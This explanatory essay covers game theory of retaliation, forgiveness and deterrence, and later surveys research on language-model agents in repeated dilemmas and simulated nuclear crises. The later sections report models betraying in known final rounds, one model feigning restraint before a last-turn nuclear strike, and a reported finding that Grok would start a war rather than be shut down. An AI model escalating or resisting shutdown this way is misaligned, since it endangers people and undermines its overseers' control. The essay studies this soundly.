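A genuine desire for revenge can thus make a threat credible even when there is no later opponent to deter. But someone who wants revenge may also take it in ordinary disputes from which both sides could have recovered. And after a nuclear attack, as Lewis stressed, revenge would fall mostly on people who had no say in the decision to attack.

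### Punishment by those who survive

Allies or other third parties may have a reason to punish the aggressor even when the victim no longer does. They still have a future, so punishing one aggressor may deter the next from attacking them. An aggressor that expects them to act can be deterred even if its attack would certainly destroy the victim at once.

Third parties, however, also have more to lose. The aggressor can threaten them in turn or offer them a profitable peace, and each may prefer to let another ally punish the aggressor. In the first survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, between 42% and 47% of the British respondents supported using missiles or aircraft to help Estonia despite the nuclear threat. Even with that much public support, an aggressor might reasonably doubt that the British government would take the risk.

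## Why does tit-for-tat become dangerous when mistakes happen?

A false alarm can start a war, as in Schelling's example of a seagull mistaken for an attacking plane. Reciprocity can also turn a mistake into a conflict, because a player who reciprocates strictly punishes a mistake as if it were a deliberate betrayal. The other side, which meant no harm, then sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliates.

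### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 3, Ann means to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Points for Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
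| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |

From round 3 on, Ann and Ben average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although neither intended to betray the other. The same happens if Ann cooperates in round 3 but Ben misreads her move as a defection. He defects in round 4, she copies him in round 5, and they keep taking turns defecting.

Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the other player defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake. Over a very long game, they both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in a quarter and take turns defecting in the other half, so they average 2.25 points each. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the formula for this average, and *Automata representation of successful strategies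 for social dilemmas* points out that two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would do just as well.

Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise tit-for-tat's long-run average payoff, because peaceful spells and feuds both last until the next mistake and so lengthen equally. This explains why Molander (1985) found, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that even arbitrarily low levels of random error, or noise, drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance.

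But the damage takes time to appear. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and a ten-round relationship has about an 82% chance of avoiding one. Mistakes are therefore most likely in long relationships, where players also have the most reason to reciprocate.

### How much forgiveness can a player afford?

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives each defection with probability g. Once either side forgives a defection, both return to cooperating. A mistake leads to an average of two retaliations if g is 1/3, and nine if g is 1/10.

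Too much generosity invites betrayal. Someone who betrays a generous player once and then cooperates gains 2 points in the first round, by earning 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the betrayer 3 points. If the players care only about their long-run averages, the betrayal brings no gain when

2 ≤ 3(1 − g),

so g can be at most 1/3. Permanent defection is easier to deter. It earns 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g, which exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2.

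Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a general theorem that also covers every betrayer with a more complicated plan. With these payoffs, it gives the same two limits, 1/3 and 1/2, and no opponent can average more than 3 points against a generous player who stays within both limits.

When g is exactly 1/3, though, an opponent can betray in every second round and still average 3 points, the same as by always cooperating, while the generous player's average falls to about 2.17. Akin therefore calls a strategy "good" only if any such betrayal lowers the opponent's average, which here requires a g slightly below 1/3.

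A player can forgive fewer defections when the future is shorter. With a discount factor of δ, the betrayer counts the later punishment at only δ times its value, so the limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). At δ = 0.9, a player can forgive about 26% of defections. At δ = 2/3, where ordinary tit-for-tat only just deters a brief betrayal, the player can't forgive any.

The best-known support for generous tit-for-tat comes from Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations of populations in which successful strategies spread and moves sometimes go wrong. As Grim (1996) recounts in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, the final winner was generous tit-for-tat rather than ordinary tit-for-tat. The winning version had a probability g of about 1/3 of cooperating after the other player defected.

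### Accepting blame for a mistake

A generous player forgives deliberate betrayals as often as accidents. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by keeping track of who is in the wrong. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. Contrite players defect only when they are in good standing and the other player is not.

If Ann and Ben both follow this rule and Ann defects by accident, she loses her good standing. In the next round she cooperates while Ben retaliates, and he keeps his good standing because she provoked him. Ann accepts this single retaliation, and both cooperate from then on. A player who defects deliberately can't count on being forgiven.

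Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that began with populations of constant defectors, with the reward for betrayal set slightly higher, at 5.5 points. In 79 of them, contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it took over. But the simulated players made mistakes only in carrying out their own moves and always saw the other side's moves correctly.

Contrition works only when both players agree that a mistake took place, so it fails when one of them misreads a move. If Ben wrongly believes that Ann has defected, he retaliates and thinks he is justified. Ann knows that she cooperated, so she sees Ben's move as unprovoked and feels justified in retaliating too. They then take turns punishing each other, just as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

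The better remedy also depends on the opponent. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat does very well against players who have not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation faster among players who have.

Two other rules recover from both kinds of mistake, but each has a weakness:

- **Pavlov** players cooperate if both sides made the same move in the previous round, and defect otherwise. After a mistake both defect once and then both cooperate. With the standard payoffs, however, a betrayal followed by that one round of mutual defection earns 5 + 1 points, the same as two rounds of cooperation, so anyone who discounts the future at all does better by betraying.
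- **Tit-for-two-tats** players retaliate only after two defections in a row, so a single accident has no consequences. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes the rule as resistant to exploitation. That is true of constant defectors, but an opponent who knows the rule can defect in every second round, never suffer retaliation, and average 4 points.

### When any retaliation might be the last

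In these games, each side loses half a point per round during a feud. A feud is far more serious if a retaliation can set off an irreversible conflict. The escalation risk, h, is the probability that any one retaliation does so. The following calculation is a hypothetical example that ignores any errors after the first.

After the initial mistake, the injured side lets the matter drop with probability g, and the feud is over. Otherwise it retaliates. The retaliation leads to catastrophe with probability h, and if it doesn't, the other side faces the same choice. If P is the probability that the feud eventually ends in catastrophe, then

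P = (1 − g)[h + (1 − h)P].

Solving for P gives

P = (1 − g)h / (g + (1 − g)h).

The table shows the result for three levels of escalation risk. Contrite players retaliate exactly once after a mistake in carrying out a move, so their risk is h.

| Rule that both sides follow | h = 0.1% | h = 1% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (g = 0) | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| Generous, g = 0.1 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
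| Generous, g = 1/3 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| Contrite, after a mistake in carrying out a move | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Contrite, after a misread move | Certain | Certain | Certain |

Under strict tit-for-tat, a feud with any escalation risk above zero continues until it causes a catastrophe, unless the relationship ends first for some other reason. If each retaliation has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe (h = 1%), the cumulative chance reaches one half only after 69 retaliations. At the same h, forgiving one defection in ten cuts the eventual risk from certainty to 8%, and forgiving one in three cuts it to 2%.

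The 2% risk applies to each mistake, so if ten mistakes each start a feud, the total risk at g = 1/3 is about 18%. Preventing mistakes still matters because forgiveness only limits what happens after one.

The ceiling of 1/3 on generosity may also be too strict in such a setting, since it counts only the points lost in ordinary retaliation. Suppose the betrayer would also lose 300 points in a catastrophe, and each retaliation has a 1% chance of causing one. The betrayer's expected loss from each retaliation then rises by 3 points, and a player can forgive up to two-thirds of defections before a brief betrayal becomes worthwhile. The ceiling returns to 1/3 if the betrayer expects to escape the catastrophe, and restraint has its own drawbacks against a rival that provokes on purpose.

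### Retaliating against the wrong party

Ann and Ben at least know who they are playing against. A government that discovers a cyberattack may not know who launched it, or even whether there was one. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of what happened. The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and each has happened in practice:

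- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. It was a test by hackers working for the party's own Michigan branch.
- **Detection failure.** For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage for centrifuge breakdowns that the Stuxnet computer worm was causing.
- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where they seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

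In the model, retaliating against the guilty party is worth y to the defender, where y is between 0 and 1. Retaliating against an innocent party is worth y − 1, which is a loss. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is 1/2, the defender needs to be more than 50% sure. If a wrong retaliation could start an irreversible conflict, the loss from it might be 100 times the benefit of a correct one, and the defender would need to be more than 99% sure.

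A potential attacker compares the chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks with the chance if it doesn't. If those chances are 70% and 20%, only the difference of 50 percentage points discourages an attack. Retaliating against an innocent party therefore weakens deterrence, because it reduces what that party gains by behaving well.

Uncertainty about who attacked also means that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others can attack at lower risk, because the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less. For example, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures.

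In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, but other improvements in the evidence can backfire. Baliga and colleagues give an example with one attacker, say North Korea, and a defender who retaliates only when at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. The alarm goes off 75% of the time when there is an attack and 25% of the time when there isn't. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25% of the time.

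Now suppose the defender learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code now seems more likely to be false, so the defender is more reluctant to act on it. North Korea can exploit this reluctance, and the attack rate rises to 33%.

A defender who can commit to a policy in advance does better. In another of the paper's examples, a defender who can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the signal is weak or strong. A defender who can commit retaliates three-quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one, and attacks become rarer. Credible punishment after strong evidence deters so many attacks that most of the remaining weak signals are false alarms. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, therefore recommend aggressive retaliation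 when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

This restraint is better targeted than that of generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random. But the model ends after one retaliation, so a wrongly accused party never hits back, and it assumes that the defender survives the attack and wants to respond. Baliga and colleagues suggest that in a fuller model, mistaken identity might even stop a conflict from spreading. A country that suffers a mistaken retaliation may do nothing if it cannot tell who was behind it, which could happen after an anonymous cyberattack but is unlikely after an airstrike.

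### The U-2 over Cuba, 1962

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to respond to such an event by attacking the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. In the White House tapes, he describes the shootdown as a Soviet escalation, so he held back without knowing that it was anything but deliberate.

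In fact, Moscow had not ordered it. Soviet generals in Cuba gave the order on their own authority when they could not reach their commander. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, seems to have been confused about it himself, since he wrote to Fidel Castro the next day as if the Cubans had fired. In the terms of the repeated game, the Soviet side had made a mistake in carrying out its move, and an American strike would have been the first retaliation in the chain. (Designers of crisis simulations for AI agents sometimes include accidents of this kind.)

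Such a strike would also have been riskier than Kennedy knew. About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, and they had tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not identified.

Kennedy's response to the attack was closer to tit-for-two-tats than to unconditional restraint. American reconnaissance flights were to continue, and he expected to strike back if the other side fired on them again. That evening his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador of this and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. On October 28, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

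The case shows that a leader can skip a planned retaliation and still get most of what he wants, and that a provocation at the worst possible moment can be the work of subordinates. It can't show that a strike on one missile site would have led to nuclear war, because nobody knows how Khrushchev would have replied. It also doesn't show that restraint brought the settlement. The naval blockade, the threat of invasion and the offer on Turkey all gave Khrushchev reasons to settle, and he might have accepted the same terms after a limited strike.

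### The missile that India fired by accident, 2022

On March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile crashed in Pakistan near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometers inside the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged some property. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from its launch in India.

Pakistan did not fire back. It announced the incident the next day, protested to India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, and demanded an explanation and a joint investigation. India acknowledged on March 11 that it had accidentally fired the missile during routine maintenance, and called the event deeply regrettable. In August its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan rejected the Indian inquiry as inadequate and continued to ask why India had not told it immediately.

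Pakistan held back for two days before India admitted anything, so an apology cannot explain its initial restraint. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss. If that is right, Pakistan came close to retaliating, and its reading of the evidence prevented it. India's admission then made it easier to drop the matter, much as contrition does in the repeated game.

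Much of that evidence was unusually favorable. A single unarmed missile in peacetime makes little sense as an attack, and the two countries had renewed a ceasefire along their disputed frontier in Kashmir a year earlier. The missile had also landed before Pakistan's leaders had to decide anything, so waiting exposed them to little further harm. The same missile during a crisis, or one that hit a city or an air base, would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident.

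Pakistan showed restraint after an apparent accident in 2022, but it retaliated against a deliberate attack in May 2025. India had fired missiles at targets in Pakistan after militants killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. The comparison suggests that a government can forgive an apparent accident without committing itself to forgive an attack. But too much else differed between 2022 and 2025 to tell whether Pakistan's earlier restraint made India more willing to strike.

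## How do AI agents behave when the future is short or defeat is final?

Companies and armed forces have begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to negotiate and to analyze crises. Researchers have therefore put these systems into repeated prisoner's dilemmas and simulated nuclear standoffs to see when they cooperate, retaliate or strike first. The studies involve three conditions that are easy to confuse:

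- **A short horizon.** Another round is unlikely, but nobody knows which round will be the last. This is a low δ.
- **A fixed deadline.** Everyone knows which round is the last, so nobody can punish a betrayal in that round.
- **An unrecoverable loss.** One outcome removes a player or permanently worsens its position, however many rounds remain.

A fixed deadline and a permanent defeat can occur separately. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma has a deadline, but no player can eliminate another. The split-or-flip game had no fixed last round, but the loser of a fight never recovered. An agent's behavior under one condition may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior under the other.

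### Short horizons in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, revived Axelrod's tournaments with language models among the players. Each of the main tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a model from OpenAI and one from Google's Gemini family. All players played each other for the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. Before every move, a prompt gave the models the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round.

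That chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The table shows what a player can expect to earn against grim trigger, calculated with the formulas for the repeated game, and how often the two models cooperated with all opponents.

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from steady cooperation | Points from constant defection | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
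| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation fell sharply where defecting scored better, consistent with the theory and with the direction of Dal Bó's results for students. OpenAI's model cooperated even more than before and died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

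OpenAI's model usually retaliated when it could, defecting in the next round in five of the six cases where a match continued after an opponent had exploited it. But three in four matches ended before a victim could respond, so retaliating gave it little protection. When explaining one move, the model cited the 75% chance that the match would end but still wrote that cooperating might build trust.

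The evidence is limited because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and OpenAI's model made 194 decisions in the 75% tournament. Both models, gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, were small and built for speed and low cost. An older pair of models showed a similar contrast between the 10% and 25% conditions. Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while OpenAI's stayed at about 80%.

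The extinction of OpenAI's model also makes the difference in scores look larger than it was. The model averaged 2.17 points a move over the whole tournament, against Gemini's 2.21, but the rule for assigning copies magnified differences within each phase. The extinction also does not show how a model behaves when it could lose everything. No player could eliminate another within a match, and the prompt, as Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it, asked the models to maximize their score without mentioning that low scorers would disappear.

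A long horizon does not guarantee cooperation either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told agents there was a high chance of another round, typically 99%, and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less as they saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

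Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one restored much of the cooperation, so prompt length alone did not cause the drop. Liu and colleagues explain the drop as something like a feud between tit-for-tat players, except that the record of past defections stays visible and encourages more defection.

### What happens in a known last round

To study last-round behavior, an experimenter has to tell the players which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had judged the models' steady cooperation against the theory for a game with a known end. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never mentioned that number, so the models' cooperation in round 15 cannot show how they act in a round they know is the last.

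Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did state the number of rounds. The study tested 25 models on 38 games, and three patterns appeared in the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and similar games:

- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round.
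- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. Affonso puts the usual figure for people in a last round at 10% to 20%.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Gemini's sudden change is strong evidence of a last-round effect. Under backward induction, Gemini would defect from the start, but that assumes the opponent reasons the same way. Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. This earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout or defecting from the ninth round on.

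Claude's result is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to such choices. The opponents may also explain much of the decline from the first round to the last, because the most advanced models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. So it may have kept reciprocating to the end without reacting to the deadline. These models also played each opponent only once per game, so the individual percentages are rough.

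In other experiments, cooperation faded gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource or chose how much to produce in a shared market. The researchers then fitted a formula to the agents' choices and written reasoning, in which each agent weights the others' payoffs in proportion to the share of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, this weight falls by half by the midpoint and reaches zero at the end, so the agent then maximizes only its own payoff. But some of the prompts explained the benefits of cooperating and advised agents to punish exploitation, so the formula partly describes how Gemini follows advice.

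Smaller models seem to react more to the description of a game than to its last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed end. But none of the models tested worked backward from the last round.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation among small models in ten-round games broke down irregularly, without the clear switch to defection near the end that people often show. The researchers also added a sentence reminding the models that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. The payoffs stayed the same, but the gap between one reasoning model's cooperation with generous opponents and with exploitative ones widened from 53 to 80 percentage points. A prompt that stresses a deadline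 may therefore also change behavior for reasons that have little to do with the incentives.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

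The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. Scores began at 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and at 850 for threatening a strategic strike.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had an explicit deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

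| | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900. In open-ended games it usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, when Gemini had just predicted a conventional offensive.

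Threats seldom made the other side back down. After nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. The models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting line, made up 6.9% of choices.

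*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a statement from Payne's university, King's College London, reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. A model chose it in only one of those cases, when Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a crisis about fear of a first strike.

The simulation's accident rule produced the other two full nuclear wars. The rule had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew when it did. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule escalated both. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, objects to Payne's remark that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. The objection is fair, but an expanded nuclear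 campaign is already a nuclear attack, so the objection affects the count of full nuclear wars more than it affects our understanding of how GPT-5.2 behaves under a deadline.

### What the deadline results can support

Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because they were part of the scenarios and were not varied separately. For example, the crises about a regime's survival and fear of a first strike had deadlines, while those about shifting power and an alliance's credibility did not. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because time was running out, because it stood to lose everything, or because those scenarios encouraged more force. Payne thinks the deadline is the most likely explanation, since each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

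The samples are also small. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a gap as large as 0 wins in 4 versus 6 wins in 8 would still appear about 6% of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's peak escalation is stronger evidence than its win rate, because a win also depends on the opponent's mistakes.

The scoring also matters, because Payne's tables record every game as a win for one side. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars knocked out its opponent on the last turn. This is closer to the case in the constructed game where the victor gains than to the one where both sides are ruined. A player that expects to lose at the deadline has little reason to hold back if a massive strike can still win. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from the models playing their assigned roles.

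A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed set in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They repeated every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

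GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study. Part of the gap between the studies comes from counting games instead of decisions, since a 2% chance per decision would add up to about 28% over a typical 16-turn game. The rest may come from the assigned roles and an opponent that keeps escalating, neither of which is part of a single multiple-choice question.

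The benchmark also shows that one run is not enough, because models often answer the same prompt differently. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Payne's games, by contrast, used fictional countries.

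Models have also escalated in other simulations, but these do not establish why. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested earlier models and found that all five escalated in hard-to-predict ways, with arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear attacks. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown.

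Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model also decides what happens in a wargame, it shapes both what the players attempt and whether those attempts succeed. Matlin would use such games to expose weaknesses in AI advisers, but not to inform real plans without a documented safety case. The same caution seems sensible for Payne's results, which show that some models can escalate badly under some conditions but do not show how often an AI adviser would do so in a real crisis.

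### Newer models

All of these experiments used models that have since been superseded, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso's data suggest that old results may not hold for newer models. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over four generations. By contrast, OpenAI's model was trusting and Gemini was ruthless in Payne and Alloui-Cros's earlier tournaments.

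No published study has repeated Payne's crises with models from late 2026. The closest is an informal test from November, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). It asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own country's civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when those civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of it.

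The test does not measure the effect of deadlines, and it involves a choice between two equal losses, not a contest one side can win. But it shows that models released under the same version number can behave very differently in a crisis, so a result for one is poor evidence about the others.

### Has anyone tested a loss that is final?

Several studies include a final loss, but none isolates its effect. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues comes closest. In some versions of each escalation scenario, they added a sentence saying the country's survival was at risk and another that raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often. The increases were 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. No model chose nuclear options significantly less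 often.

These effects are modest, and either sentence could have caused them. A model that reads about a possible nuclear strike may recommend one because the prompt suggested it. The models also gave a single piece of advice and faced no consequences for it, so the test measures how they respond to a description of danger, not how they play a game in which they can be eliminated.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) combines even more conditions. In its prompt, a model advises a country that is competing for a resource. A summit in one round will freeze the situation permanently, and the country's leaders expect to win. Only this country has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the rival and wins the game at once. A high rate of strikes could therefore come from the deadline, the permanent outcome, the rival's inability to retaliate or the reward for attacking.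 The language of reasoning also affected some models, which recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the study.

Fitoussi's summary also reports that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would drag its country into war rather than be switched off. Being switched off would be a final loss for the model itself, but the result comes from the same informal tests.

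The table shows which conditions each of the main studies covers.

| Study | Short horizon | Fixed deadline | Unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Tested directly | No | Only between phases, outside the matches |
| Affonso | No | Tested by comparing rounds | No |
| Yao and colleagues | No | Tested by comparing rounds | No |
| Payne | No | Varied together with the scenario | Possible in the games, but not varied separately |
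| Jensen and colleagues | No | No | Described in the prompt, together with a nuclear strike |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | No | Included in the prompt | Included in the prompt |

The evidence is strongest for known last rounds, where at least some models clearly exploit the lack of later punishment. The evidence for short horizons is weaker and comes mainly from one set of single runs with small models. There is no clean test of how models behave when a loss cannot be recovered.

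Such a test would not be hard to design. The same models could play four versions of one game, with or without a known last round and with or without a move that permanently removes the other player. Experimenters could also vary how much the survivor earns alone. In the constructed game, that amount determined whether elimination made attacking more or less tempting. A model that attacked equally often whatever the survivor earned would be reacting to how dramatic the situation is rather than to its incentives.

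## How much exploitation is worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe?

Forgiving an accident does little harm, but a rival that provokes on purpose may keep doing it if nobody punishes it. Restraint lowers the risk of a catastrophe but makes an agent more exploitable, meaning others can gain more at its expense. Whether restraint is worthwhile depends mainly on how many more provocations it invites and how likely retaliation is to escalate.

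### A worked example

Suppose an agent that never retaliates suffers 10 provocations a year, while one that always retaliates suffers only 1. Either agent loses 1 point from each provocation and 1,000 from a catastrophe. These numbers are invented. As before, h is the risk that each retaliation escalates.

A player who never retaliates loses 10 points a year. One who always retaliates loses 1 point from the provocation and an expected 1,000h points from the risk of catastrophe, so both policies lose the same amount when h is 0.9%.

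A middle course is to impose a reversible penalty, such as suspending a shipment or freezing a payment. Suppose the victim loses 0.5 points each time it does this, and provocations fall to 3 a year. The victim then loses 4.5 points a year, 3 from the provocations and 1.5 from the penalties.

| Escalation risk (h) | Never retaliate | Always retaliate | Reversible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 4.5 |
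| 1% | 10 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 51 | 4.5 |

If the penalty itself never escalates, it is always better than doing nothing here, and it is better than retaliation when h is above 0.35%. But the victim imposes it three times a year, so even a small risk adds up, and a penalty with more than about a 0.18% chance of causing the catastrophe is worse than doing nothing.

In practice, nobody knows the risk of catastrophe, h, precisely. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is only 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average risk is then 1.08%, so a government that always retaliates can expect to lose 11.8 points a year, more than if it never retaliated. Even a fairly small chance that the risk is high can therefore justify restraint.

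Restraint is also risky, because a provocation can cause a catastrophe even if the victim does nothing. If each provocation has a 0.1% chance of doing so, a victim who never retaliates loses 20 points a year instead of 10, and the break-even value of h doubles to 1.8%.

### Provocation in small steps

An opponent can use what strategists call salami tactics, keeping each provocation too small to be worth the risk of answering. When h is 1%, retaliating has an expected loss of 10 points, so a victim that considers each step separately may accept a 9-point loss. After 100 such steps it has lost 900 points, nearly as much as it would lose in the catastrophe it wanted to avoid.

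The victim can set a fixed limit on its total losses, for example by announcing that it will respond once they reach 50 points in a year. This caps the losses if the opponent believes the threat, but it also tells the opponent how much it can safely take. The opponent may doubt the threat, because the step that crosses the limit is no bigger than the earlier ones, and responding to it would risk a catastrophe. The threat is more credible if carrying it out would do the victim little harm, such as refusing to make any more deals.

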